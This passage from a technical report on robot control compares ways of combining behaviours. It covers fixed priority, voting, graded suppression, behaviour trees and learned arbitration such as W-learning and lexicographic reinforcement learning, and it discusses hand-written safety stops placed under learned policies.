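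However, enough weak votes for a command can outweigh a strong vote against it. The example could have two more behaviours, one that favours holding the present heading and one that follows the corridor, each giving 1 to straight ahead and 0 to everything else. With equal weights, the total for straight ahead would rise from −0.3 to 1.7, just above the 1.6 for +60 degrees. The robot would then drive into the obstacle, even though neither new behaviour is faulty and Avoid is unchanged. A builder can prevent this by treating Avoid's lowest scores as a veto, which restores a fixed priority for the dangerous commands and leaves the other commands to the vote.

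Some compromises between behaviours are dangerous. Kaminka describes a robot with a distant goal and a nearby obstacle. One behaviour votes to drive fast towards the goal, another votes to stop for the obstacle, and the robot settles on a medium speed. DAMN avoids this by handling speed differently from steering. Each speed behaviour sets a maximum speed, and the vehicle uses the lowest of these.

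Speed and steering also have to fit together. If one behaviour decides the speed and another the turn, the robot may make a sharp turn meant for slow driving at a speed meant for a straight line. On flat ground, a robot on the point of tipping over in a turn of radius r has the speed:

> v = √(η·g·r)

Here g is gravitational acceleration, and η is the sideways distance from the centre of gravity to the wheels divided by the height of the centre of gravity. If the delivery robot's centre of gravity is 40 centimetres high and 20 centimetres in from the wheels, η is 0.5, and the robot will tip over at about 1.6 metres a second in a turn with a radius of half a metre. Because the tipping speed depends on the turn, many speed behaviours in DAMN take the chosen turn as an input.

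Kaminka also shows how to change the weights to suit the situation. In an example with four possible headings, the robot takes 30 degrees when the weights are equal. Near an obstacle, the controller doubles the avoidance weight and halves the goal weight, and the robot takes 160 degrees instead. Far from obstacles, the controller does the reverse, and the robot takes −20 degrees, a heading that the avoidance behaviour had scored negatively. These weights are so unequal that the controller comes close to switching between two fixed rankings.

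Rosenblatt and Payton's second principle allows any behaviour to read another's internal scores as well as its output. This preserves information but also creates the kind of hidden dependency that made finished subsumption layers hard to change.

### Graded priority

A designer can keep an order of priority but let it act by degrees. Connell proposed a graded form of suppression in which each behaviour sends a strength S between 0 and 1 along with its command D, which it has already multiplied by that strength. With 2 as the dominant input and 1 as the weaker one, the node's output is:

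> D = D2 + D1(1 − S2)
>
> S = S2 + S1(1 − S2)

When S2 = 1, the dominant command completely replaces the other, as in ordinary suppression, and when S2 = 0, the other command passes unchanged. Graphics software uses the same formula to lay a partly transparent picture over another. As with suppression, only the order of the behaviours matters in a chain of these nodes, not how the designer groups them.

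This works well for speed. Suppose the delivery robot's goal behaviour commands 0.8 metres a second at full strength, and the stop behaviour's strength rises from 0 when a person is 1.5 metres away to 1 at half a metre. At 1 metre the stop behaviour's strength is 0.5, so the robot drives at 0.4 metres a second. The robot slows smoothly as it gets closer and stops at half a metre, and no number of lower-ranked behaviours can override that stop.

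Blending two safe headings can steer the robot into an obstacle, even though a speed halfway between two safe speeds is also safe. In the five-heading example, suppose Avoid outputs −60 degrees with a strength that grows as the obstacle gets closer, while Goal outputs +30 degrees at full strength. When Avoid's strength reaches one third, the combined heading is −20 + 20 = 0 degrees, straight at the obstacle.

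Null-space control is stricter. The higher task fully controls the directions of movement it needs, and the lower task acts only in directions that don't disturb the higher one. Yoshihiko Nakamura and colleagues developed this kind of task priority for robot arms in the 1980s, and Gianluca Antonelli, Filippo Arrichiello and Stefano Chiaverini later applied it to behaviours on mobile robots.

For a robot on a floor, let n be an arrow of length 1 pointing at the obstacle, r the speed at which the higher task lets the robot approach it, and g the velocity that the lower task asks for. The robot's velocity is:

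> u = r·n + (g − (g·n)n)

The bracket removes the part of g that points towards or away from the obstacle. In the example, Goal outputs 0.87 forwards and 0.5 to the right. If the higher task sets r to zero, only the 0.5 to the right remains, and the robot slides sideways around the obstacle. A robot with ordinary wheels has to turn first.

The same formula also removes any movement away from the obstacle, so the robot can't leave once it has gone round. The designer has to switch the higher task off when it no longer matters. A safety filter with a control barrier function doesn't have this problem, because it limits only movement towards the obstacle.

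The lower tasks may also have no directions left to use. On a floor there are only two, so two independent tasks of this kind leave none for a third. A robot arm with seven joints has seven. Holding the hand at a given position and angle uses six, and a lower task can use the seventh to swing the elbow clear of a shelf without moving the hand.

### Selecting by urgency

A fixed order of priority between feeding and avoiding danger can't change with how hungry the animal is or how far away the danger is. Vertebrates appear to use something more flexible. Prescott and colleagues propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that influence the nervous system at many levels, act as a central switch between competing actions. They suggest adding a similar switch to layered robots.

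In the computer models, each behaviour sends the switch a salience, a number for how urgent the behaviour is at that moment. The switch holds all the behaviours back by default and releases the one with the highest salience. A feedback loop then boosts that behaviour so that it tends to keep control.

The boost has the same effect as a pair of separate thresholds. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* describes a test with two behaviours of equal salience and a noisy input. A rule that took the larger number switched between them 500 times in 1,000 steps, while the basal ganglia model switched twice.

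Calculating the salience is harder than comparing it. Tyrrell shows why with hunger and the sight of food. Adding the two makes a full animal try to eat because it can see food. Multiplying them gives a starving animal with no food in view a salience of zero, so it doesn't go looking for any. The formula hunger × (food in view + 0.2) avoids both errors, but the designer has to find such a formula for every need and put all the results on one scale.

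In the five-heading example, selection by urgency gives −60 degrees if Avoid is more urgent and +30 if Goal is. It never gives +60, because the winning behaviour still sends only its top-ranked command. The method improves the choice between behaviours but does not find a compromise between their preferences.

A 2026 experiment with small evolved robots, in the same paper, also shows that a good switch cannot make up for unsuitable behaviours. Two simulated robots had to find a patch of food that each could detect only by driving over it, and their score was the share of time they spent there. Robots controlled only by a neural network scored an average of 0.587 over three runs. They scored 0.257 in a single run when the same kind of network had to compete, through a basal ganglia model, with built-in behaviours for exploring and avoiding obstacles.

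The built-in behaviours took control about a third of the time, mostly when the robots were away from the food, and interrupted the network's search. Avoidance also treated the other robot as an obstacle, although both robots needed to be on the same patch. When evolution could adjust the priorities too, the average score rose to 0.362. In all three runs, evolution weakened the link from the obstacle detector to avoidance, from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79. The paper presents this as a warning about fixed priorities as well, but it didn't test a fixed ranking of the same behaviours, so we can't tell whether one would have done better or worse.

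### Behaviour trees

A behaviour tree deals mainly with the organisation of a task. Many times a second, the controller sends a signal called a tick from the top of the tree to the branches. Each branch answers "success", "failure" or "running". Two kinds of node do most of the work:

- A fallback node tries its branches in order and stops at the first that does not fail.
- A sequence node runs its branches in order and stops at the first that has not yet succeeded.

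Colledanchise and Ögren prove in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* that behaviour trees can express subsumption. All the behaviours go under one fallback node, with the highest priority first. Each behaviour returns "failure" if it doesn't need to act and "running" if it does. The tick moves past each behaviour that returns "failure" and stops at the first that returns "running", which is the fixed-priority rule.

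In the proof, subsumption is a ranked list, which only roughly describes a network like Allen's. A designer could probably rebuild the whole network inside a tree, but not with a single fallback node.

Trees can also do things that a plain ranked list can't. The delivery robot's might look like this:

```
fallback
    stop for people
    drive to the charger
    sequence
        collect the parcel
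        fallback
            drive by the corridor
            drive by the lift
        hand over the parcel
```

If the robot finds the corridor blocked, that branch returns "failure" and the robot tries the lift. The top of the tree is still a fixed ranking, so in the five-heading example the robot would turn to −60 degrees, as it would with a list.

Designers now use the same trees to direct language models. *Behavior Trees Enable Structured Programming of Language Model Agents* (2024) repeats the point that subsumption, decision trees and state machines can all be translated into behaviour trees. In *SharedKV-BT*, Wake and Wagle (2026) tested how much the structure helps a small language model direct a simulated robot that sorts four groceries into bins. The tree divided the work on each object into picking it up, moving it and putting it down. In one version the model received only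 the options for the current stage, and in the other it received all the skills, objects and destinations at every stage.

When the model was given only the options for the current stage, it chose the right skill and object for picking up in 113 of 120 saved situations, compared with 90 when it was given every option. The robot completed the whole task in 18 of 30 runs with the restricted options and in none with the full set, because after the robot picked up an object, the model kept choosing to pick one up again. The tree also checked the simulator before moving to the next stage, so the model couldn't skip a step by marking it as finished.

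The model had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have ignored the irrelevant options. Still, the fixed order of stages evidently helped a flexible component by removing unneeded choices.

### Tests on a simulated animal

Few experiments compare these rules on the same task. The most thorough is Tyrrell's, in which a simulated animal had to find several kinds of food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep itself clean, sleep safely and find mates. It chose one action at a time, often based on unreliable information. Its score was the number of times it mated in its life.

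Tyrrell tried several selection rules in four versions of this world, running each rule about 6,600 times. "Drives" gives control to the strongest need. The rigid hierarchy chooses one need and then considers only the actions that serve it. The Lorenz model treats each need as a reservoir that fills over time and empties when the animal acts on it. In the Maes network, possible actions pass activation to one another. Tyrrell developed the extended voting scheme from Rosenblatt and Payton's. The last row of the table shows a later result from Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*.

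| Rule | Standard world | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended voting | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Bryson's ordered hierarchy | 9.12 | 4.02 | 9.67 | 11.23 | 8.51 |

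On Tyrrell's results alone, voting looks clearly better than choosing one need at a time, and Tyrrell attributes much of the advantage to compromise. But the advantage is uneven, and in variant 1, where the animal saw less well in some conditions, extended voting beat the rigid hierarchy by only 0.13, about one standard error of the difference.

Voting also needed considerable revision. The first version, which only added the votes, scored zero in every world because it did not favour eating food over approaching it. Another version that only added votes chose movements too often, probably because movements collected small votes from many needs. Tyrrell's final rule gives extra weight to the strongest vote for an action and the strongest against it, and penalises rewards that are distant or uncertain.

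Bryson then entered an animal that followed an ordered list. Leaving out some details, its priorities were:

```
a predator is near:             freeze or run away
a mate is near:                 court and mate
getting lost:                   head for home
it is late:                     go home       (then pause this rule)
no condition:                   look around   (then pause this rule)
it is day:                      use food or water if needed, or move on
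it is night, and at home:       sleep
```

After acting, each of these two rules stays inactive for at least five cycles so that lower-ranking rules can run. Without these pauses, "look around" would always apply and the animal would never eat. The order is still fixed, but a high-ranking behaviour can't keep control merely because its condition stays true.

This animal beat extended voting in three of the four worlds and lost in variant 3, where running and mating used less energy. The small difference in the overall average was not statistically significant. When Bryson made food much scarcer, the ordered animal mated 8.17 times in the standard world, compared with 4.77 for the voting animal, and again lost only in variant 3.

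Bryson's design was also much simpler, with 26 thresholds compared with 264 weights in Tyrrell's network. Bryson programmed it in about six days but spent much longer testing it. To improve the score in variant 3, Bryson removed the only part of the design that looked for compromises.

Bryson had the advantage of knowing the score to beat. Bryson ran 4,400 trials with random settings for six thresholds, then ran the most promising settings again, and the best set raised the average score by 25 per cent. Without that gain, the animal would have scored roughly 7.3 in the standard world, below Tyrrell's 8.09. But Tyrrell had also spent a long time adjusting equations and parameters, and Bryson does not report retuning either animal for the worlds with scarce food.

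These results are strong evidence against the view that a ranked list always performs worse than a rule that combines preferences. They are weaker evidence about subsumption itself, which Tyrrell left out because it was too poorly defined to test. Performance also varied more within each approach than between the best examples of each. Voting scored from 0 to 8.31 and ordered choice from 6.11 to 8.51, so a designer may gain more from improving the conditions and scores the rule uses than from changing the rule.

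### Several rules in one robot

A designer can use different rules to combine behaviours in different parts of a system. *Critical Analysis of Programming in Societies of Behaviors* (Cudhea, 1986) reviews an early proposal by Leslie Kaelbling of the research institute SRI. Kaelbling objected to simple weighted votes because each behaviour has to judge how relevant its own suggestion is, and so needs information about situations outside its own job. Kaelbling moved that judgement into mediators, small programs that each combine the suggestions of a few behaviours. A mediator's output can feed another mediator, forming a tree, and each mediator can use its own rule, such as weighted addition or fixed priorities.

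A designer who adds a behaviour to such a tree has to change at most the mediators between that behaviour and the root. Cudhea points out that the scheme allows a designer to replace the whole tree with one enormously complicated mediator, so the benefit depends on keeping each mediator small.

The delivery robot could use a fixed priority for stopping, graded suppression for slowing down near people, a vote with a veto for steering, and a behaviour tree for the steps of the delivery. Designers could then change the steering vote without affecting stopping, as long as the stop behaviour had its own path to the motors.

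| Method | Heading in the example | When it fits | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | −60° | One purpose must always win, and its favourite command is good enough | It discards second choices |
| Vector summing | −12° with favourite headings, about +82° with a push straight back | Smooth movement among scattered obstacles, with little computing power | Forces can cancel or point between two safe routes |
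| Voting | +60° | Several commands are acceptable, and each behaviour can score them all | Many weak votes can outweigh a danger unless it has a veto |
| Graded suppression | Anything from +30° to −60° | Commands such as speed, where a value in between is safe | Headings in between may not be safe |
| Null-space control | +90° | The robot has more directions of movement than the main task needs | Lower tasks can run out of directions |
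| Selection by urgency | −60° or +30° | Needs grow and shrink, so the right order changes | All needs have to be on one scale |
| Behaviour tree | −60° | The task has many steps and ways to recover from failure | It organises choices but does not find compromises |

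## Using learned behaviours or a learned order

All these ways of combining behaviours need somebody to write the behaviours, and most also need a hand-set order, weights or scale of urgency. A robot can learn some of these by trial and error instead. Under the fixed-priority rule, a designer can keep the order and let the robot learn the action f_i of each behaviour, or write the actions by hand and let the robot learn when each behaviour should have control. The second choice is riskier because a badly learned order can take control away from the behaviour that stops for people, whereas a badly learned action does harm only while its own behaviour has control.

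### A robot that learned to push boxes

Connell, the builder of Herbert, later moved to IBM and tried learning the actions. In 1991 Mahadevan and Connell described OBELIX, a round robot 30 centimetres across that learned to push cardboard boxes around a laboratory. They divided the task into three behaviours and ranked them by hand:

```
UNWEDGE  if the robot is stalled:        get free
PUSH     else if it is pushing a box:    keep pushing
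FIND     else:                           look for a box
```

The robot had to learn which of five actions to take in each situation. It could drive forwards, or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. Eight sonars detected whether anything was in a near range or a far one, an infrared sensor detected an object right against the front, and the motor current showed whether the robot was stuck. These gave 18 yes-or-no readings, which could combine into about 262,000 possible situations.

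OBELIX used reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a number as a reward after each action and adjusts its choices to collect more. The particular method, Q-learning, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. The value estimates the total reward that will follow if the robot takes that action now and the best-known actions afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. After each step, the program moves the stored value towards what has just happened:

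> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β(r + γ·max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all actions b available there. β sets how far the value moves, and γ sets how much future rewards count. If a turn has a value of 0, earns a penalty of −3 and leads to a situation worth 0, its value falls to −1.5 when β is 0.5. OBELIX took the highest-valued action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, so that it kept trying alternatives.

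Each behaviour had its own rewards:

| Behaviour | Reward | Penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNWEDGE | +1 for driving forwards again | −3 for staying stalled | While stalled, and for 5 steps afterwards |
| PUSH | +1 for driving forwards against a box | −3 for losing contact | While pushing, and for 5 steps afterwards |
| FIND | +3 for driving forwards and detecting something close ahead | −1 for driving forwards and detecting nothing close | Always |

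The five extra steps serve the same purpose as the timed bit of memory that Connell used for bumps. Without them, PUSH would lose control as soon as the box slipped to one side, so it could never learn to recover the box.

In a run of 2,000 steps, the robot could visit only a tiny fraction of the possible situations, so it also had to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. One version of the program measured similarity by counting how many sensor readings differed between two situations. It weighted the "touching" and "stuck" readings so heavily that two situations that differed in either one were never treated as similar. Another version clustered situations with similar readings and values.

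The learned behaviours performed nearly as well as hand-written ones or better, although the hand-written program was still better at finding boxes. Random actions worked surprisingly well for unwedging, because a stuck robot that moves at random soon comes free.

Mahadevan and Connell then compared the three ranked behaviours with a single learned behaviour that was always active. It received a reward of 1 for pushing a box and 0 for everything else. The table shows how many of the 2,000 steps the robot spent pushing:

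| Way of grouping situations | One behaviour | Three ranked behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 35 | 72 |
| Counting different readings | 27 | 65 |

The ranked version did at least twice as well, but its best result was only 3.6 per cent of the run. Mahadevan and Connell put this down partly to the difficulty of detecting a box with sonar.

Mahadevan and Connell name two advantages of the layered structure in a companion paper, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*. Each behaviour can have its own simple reward, so rewards come more often, and its applicability condition can hold some recent history. The fixed order makes this division workable by assigning every step to exactly one behaviour. FIND always applies, so PUSH and UNWEDGE could never act unless they outranked it. If PUSH outranked UNWEDGE, a robot that had pushed its box into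 a wall might keep pushing.

The experiment does not separate these effects. The single behaviour had neither the frequent rewards nor the five-step memory, and with them it might have closed part of the gap. Mahadevan and Connell also accept that other ways of dividing the controller might work as well. Their results are therefore better evidence for dividing a task than for ranking its parts by priority.

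The priority order limited the effects of mistakes during learning, since a random action from FIND could never interrupt UNWEDGE. A delivery robot could learn its goal-seeking behaviour in the same way, with a higher-priority behaviour that stops it for people in place from the start.

### Learning when to act

Pattie Maes and Brooks did the reverse in *Learning to Coordinate Behaviors* (1990). Their six-legged robot Genghis already had a hand-built walking network. They gave it a set of ready-made leg movements and let it learn when to activate each one. Genghis received positive feedback when a trailing wheel showed that it was moving forwards, and negative feedback when its belly touched the ground.

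Each behaviour learned its own conditions without a central program. It measured how strongly its activity correlated with each kind of feedback, then searched for conditions that made good feedback more reliable. For example, swinging a leg forwards is useful if the neighbouring legs are supporting the body, but makes the robot fall if they are also in the air. Genghis learned to walk forwards, moving three legs at a time.

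Mahadevan and Connell describe this as learning the priority order. Under the fixed-priority rule, it is closer to learning the applicability conditions c_i, because each behaviour learned when to become active, not which others it outranked. Mahadevan and Connell also point out that Genghis had an easier learning problem than OBELIX in one respect. Its feedback was either good or bad and came at every step, so the robot never had to work out which of many earlier actions had led to a reward. A delivery robot that decides not to recharge may not run out of power until an hour later, and a method based on immediate feedback would probably fail to link the two.

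A learned order can also fail to account for anything the designer leaves out of the score. When evolution weakened avoidance in the two small robots of *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, it also reduced the effect of obstacles on whether the learned network took control. The researcher had set this effect to −0.3 by hand, so that an obstacle made the network less likely to take control. After evolution it was between −0.20 and +0.09. Collisions only delayed these robots. Anyone using the same method on a real robot would have to include damage in the score or keep the avoidance weights fixed.

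### Bidding for control

In *W-learning*, Humphrys (1995) wanted robots to learn the order of their behaviours instead of having a programmer set it, so he let the behaviours compete. Each module learns its own Q-values from its own rewards and suggests its best action with a bid, W. The bid is the module's expected loss if the robot follows another module's suggestion. The robot carries out the suggestion with the highest bid.

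Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two corridors, and the charger is in the right-hand one. The values come from an example by Humphrys, with the corridors added:

| Module | Left corridor | Right corridor | Loss if the other module wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Charging | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If each module bid the value of its favourite action, delivery would win by 1.1 to 0.9, and the robot would go left, leaving charging with nothing. When the modules bid their losses instead, charging wins by 0.9 to 0.1, and the robot goes right. Delivery gives up 0.1, and the two modules together get 1.9 instead of 1.1.

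Now suppose the right corridor is a long detour, worth only 0.1 to the delivery module. The module's loss from going right rises to 1.0, so it outbids charging and the robot goes left. A fixed order would need an extra condition to make the robot choose differently in these two cases because, unlike the bids, it doesn't put the modules' losses on a common scale.

A module does not need to know what the others are trying to do. Whenever another module wins, it compares the value P it expected from its own suggestion with A, the reward it received plus the value of the situation the robot reached. It then adjusts its bid:

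> W ← (1 − α)W + α(P − A)

The number α sets how far the bid moves. The winning module does not update its bid. The robot carries out the winner's chosen action, so the winner loses nothing on average, and updating would drive its bid towards zero until another module took over. Control would then keep switching between modules for ever.

Humphrys sketches a proof that the bids settle for each situation, but the winner can depend on which module started in control. Suppose module 1 loses 3 when module 2 has control, module 2 loses 9 when module 3 has control, and no other combination causes a loss. If module 2 starts, module 1 takes control by bidding 3 and keeps it, because no module loses anything under module 1. If module 3 starts, module 2 takes control by bidding 9 and keeps it, because module 1 bids only 3. A builder therefore cannot predict the winner from the modules' values alone,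 but could read it directly from a ranked list.

A year later, Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, tested bidding on a simulated house robot. The robot had to put out fires, pick up dirt, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return regularly to its charger. It gained 5 points for putting out a fire and 1 for picking up dirt, and lost 1 for getting in the family's way, with smaller amounts for other events.

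| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for the whole task | 6.3 |
| Hand-written strict order: fire, then people, then dirt | 8.6 |
| Learned losses, with each module using only its own sensors | 13.4 |
| A learned switch that picks a module | 13.6 |
| Learned losses, with every module using all the sensors | 14.9 |
| The highest expected value wins | 15.3 |
| Modules look up their losses directly | 18.2 |

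The modules could look up their losses because they all chose from the same nine movements, so each already had a value for any movement another module suggested. With eight modules, bidding took 2.3 rounds on average to settle on a winner. Letting the highest value win worked better than the versions with learned losses. Humphrys explains that the house had few situations like the one with the two corridors, because two movements that were equally good for one module were usually similar for the others too.

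The strict order scored less than half as much as the best bidding method, but the comparison gave bidding an advantage. For each bidding method, Humphrys tested about 60 combinations of reward sizes in each of about 30 generations and chose the best by the same points used in the comparison. He gives a score for only one hand-written program and describes no similar search for it. Tuning the thresholds of Bryson's simulated animal raised its average score by a quarter, which suggests that an ordered program could have gained from such a search. The house robot is good evidence that interleaving goals can help, but weaker evidence of how much bidding itself adds.

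The search also produced reward sizes from which nobody could have inferred the robot's real priorities. In the best version, the module for fires received 0.34 for putting one out and the module for dirt received 0.87 for picking some up, although the overall score valued a fire five times as highly as dirt.

### Why learned values are hard to compare

Multiplying all the delivery module's rewards by 10 raises its values for the two corridors to 11 and 10, so it still prefers the left one. But its loss rises from 0.1 to 1.0, so it now outbids the charging module and the robot goes left. Scaling the rewards therefore changes what the robot does, even though each module on its own would act as before.

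Humphrys regarded this as useful because a designer can make a predator-avoiding module stronger or weaker by changing the size of its rewards. That works if one person, or one search, sets all the rewards together, but not when a builder combines modules from several programmers who each chose a convenient reward scale.

Sooraj Bhat, Charles Isbell and Michael Mateas proved in 2006 that no rule for combining modules can avoid every difficulty of this kind. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, set out five properties that a builder would like the rule to have:

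- It works for any set of modules.
- If every module prefers the same action, the robot takes it.
- The preference between two actions does not depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one module's values by a constant does not affect the choice.
- No module gets its way all the time.

If the robot has three or more possible actions, no rule has all five. The argument treats the modules as voters and applies a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections.

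Under the theorem, a builder can choose which property to give up. Bidding gives up the fourth, as does voting that adds up scores. A fixed order gives up the last, although this application of the theorem is the author's own. In any one situation, the highest-ranked applicable behaviour decides alone. The robot never compares that behaviour's values with those of other behaviours, so their scale doesn't matter. The applicability conditions make this dictatorship tolerable, since the behaviour that stops the robot for people has control only when somebody is close.

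Simpkins and Isbell propose adding a learned arbitrator with its own reward. In their test, a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 squares had to find food and avoid a wolf, with one module for each task. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, a standard method that adds the modules' values settled at a lower score. Their arbitrator was unaffected because it learned only which module to use in each situation. It chose the wolf module when the wolf was near and the food module otherwise, much like a two-line ranked list with a learned condition for "near".

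Someone still had to choose the arbitrator's reward, which was 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. Compared with an ordinary step, being eaten was therefore as bad as finding food was good. This weighting is harmless for a rabbit that reappears elsewhere on the grid, but a robot among people would need a very different one. The arbitrator still depends on a comparison between purposes, but that comparison is now in one place where a designer can inspect it.

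Larger networks have not solved the problem of incomparable reward scales. In *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Anand and colleagues still list it among the difficulties of combining separately written modules.

### Learning under a strict order

A designer can also build the order into the learning. In lexicographic reinforcement learning, the robot first maximises its most important reward, and uses a less important reward only to decide between choices that are equally good for the more important ones. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letters of two words matter only if their first letters are the same.

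*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning methods for this problem and proves that they converge to the right result. The proof does not guarantee safe behaviour while the robot is still learning, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out.

Learned values are almost never exactly equal, so a perfectly strict rule would leave the lower goals with nothing to decide. Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a tolerance, ε. The higher goal allows an action a if:

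> max Q_1(s, b) − Q_1(s, a) ≤ ε

The lower goal then chooses among the allowed actions. In the example with five headings from −60 to +60 degrees, Avoid's scores were 0.9, 0.3, −1, 0.2 and 0.8, and Goal's were 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.8. Treating these scores as learned values gives:

| Tolerance ε | Headings that Avoid allows | Goal's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −60° | −60° |
| 0.1 | −60°, +60° | +60° |
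| 0.7 | All except 0° | +30° |

With no tolerance, the robot behaves as it would under ordinary suppression. With a tolerance of 0.1, it finds the heading good for both behaviours. A tolerance of 0.7 is probably too high, because it lets Goal pick a heading that Avoid scored at only 0.2.

Multiplying Goal's values by 1,000 would change none of these choices, since the rule never compares them with Avoid's. Rietz and colleagues' method in effect gives every forbidden action a value of minus infinity, so no reward for the lower goal can make up for it. But ε is on the scale of Avoid's own values, so a builder who multiplies those by 10 must also multiply ε by 10. Rietz and colleagues set the tolerances by hand, which they acknowledge can be hard. They suggest looking at the learned values in a few critical situations and choosing a tolerance that excludes the unwanted actions there.

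The lower goal also needs several actions to choose from. If Avoid had learned only one escape route, Goal would have nothing to choose between. Rietz and colleagues therefore train each behaviour with an extra reward for varying its actions, which helps it find many that are nearly as good as the best.

In their first test, Rietz and colleagues met the problem of the robot in front of a wall again. A simulated robot had to reach a goal at the top of a square area without hitting an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. It learned separately to avoid obstacles and to reach the goal, and they then combined the two behaviours under the strict order without further training. The robot never hit the obstacle, but from some starting points in the middle it drove into the hollow and stayed there, because its goal-seeking values were still those for a robot that could drive straight through.

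Rietz and colleagues then retrained the goal-seeking values with only the allowed actions available. Positions inside the hollow lost value because they no longer led quickly to the goal, and the robot learned to drive out and around. It performed about as well as a standard path planner. The retraining also worked with data stored from the earlier, separate training, so the robot did not need to drive again. This suggests that, in layered control, a behaviour learned alone can adjust to the layers above it without any change to them.

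The order also held during learning. In one comparison of six methods, only this method kept the avoidance penalty at zero while the robot learned to reach the goal. Some others reached the goal sooner by cutting through the obstacle. In a second test, a simulated robot arm went around a forbidden region, while a method that added the two sets of values moved the arm through it.

Both tests were simulations, and avoidance was already well learned when the second goal was added. Nothing outranks the highest behaviour while it is learning, so a real robot would need other protection during that stage, such as a padded room or a hand-written stop.

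Other papers apply the same idea to different problems. In its lane-changing example, *LPPG-RL* (2025) ranks collision avoidance first, staying in lane second and speed third. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first minimises its expected violations of norms and considers its reward last. A second version ranks reaching the goal between the two, so that the agent looks for the most compliant route that still reaches the goal. Without that rank, an agent that put compliance first might never reach the goal, because staying away could be the safest course. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* notes that some methods also let the order depend on the situation, which could suit a robot that should sometimes put balance first and sometimes the train.

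### Learned policies with a hand-written stop

Large learned models now control whole robots, and their errors are harder to foresee than those of a small module. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) write that general-purpose models have become astonishingly good at running robots, but the more versatile machines remain unreliable. They calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

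Suppose ten of those daily mistakes would bring an arm dangerously close to somebody. A separate stop that catches 99 per cent of them would miss one every ten days. It would not prevent the other 90, such as bringing a patient the wrong tablets, because a range sensor cannot detect them.

Google DeepMind described a combination of this sort when it announced Gemini Robotics-ER in March 2025. The model interprets a robot's surroundings and plans its actions. The company wrote that the model can connect to the low-level safety controllers of each type of robot, and listed the classic safety measures as avoiding collisions, limiting contact forces and keeping a mobile robot stable. Even when connected, the hand-written controllers take priority only if they can change or block the model's commands before those commands reach the motors.

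*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* cites three ways to enforce safety on a policy that is still learning. The controller can replace an unsafe action, as suppression does, change it to a nearby safe one, as a safety filter does, or remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, which amounts to a veto. Replacement is the easiest to add to a finished model, but it can keep the policy from learning about the danger. If the controller always stops a delivery robot in time, the policy never experiences the collisions its commands would have caused. The robot's good record is then evidence for the policy and the stop together, so a builder should not treat it as a reason to remove the stop.

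Menik and Jayalath (2026), in *Beyond Tasks*, propose a robot companion with collision avoidance and balance at the lowest level, close to the hardware, and skills such as following instructions at the top. A middle level, possibly learned, would handle attention, exploration and hazard avoidance. Fast responses would run on the robot, while slower planning could run on another computer, so the robot could still avoid a chair if it lost its network connection. Nobody has built this robot, and Menik and Jayalath treat how to coordinate competing demands as an open question.

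A hand-written layer can also do too much. When the two small robots had hand-set priorities, only 5 of their 46 departures from the food came just after avoidance had taken control, so interruptions to the network's search apparently caused most of the harm. That is a reason to limit the hand-written layer to stopping and slowing down, and leave exploring to the learned policy.

### Shard theory

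Some learned systems may have no separate behaviours for a designer to rank. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory (2022) is a hypothesis about how people, and perhaps trained AI systems, come to have values. On this hypothesis, rewards gradually build up "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. In one of their examples, a baby who has enjoyed juice develops a shard that steers it towards juice when juice is nearby. Several shards can be active at once, and together they shape what the person or system does. The comparison with layered robots is this report's own. A shard resembles a behaviour with an applicability condition, but the condition is learned rather than written down. Further training can change a shard's strength, so the order of influence among shards can change too. A builder could not count on switching off the newest shard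 and keeping the older ones intact, as with the layers of Genghis, or on finding a separate wire that carries the stop. In these respects such an agent would be closer to Humphrys's bidding modules than to a ranked list, but without labels showing which module made which bid.
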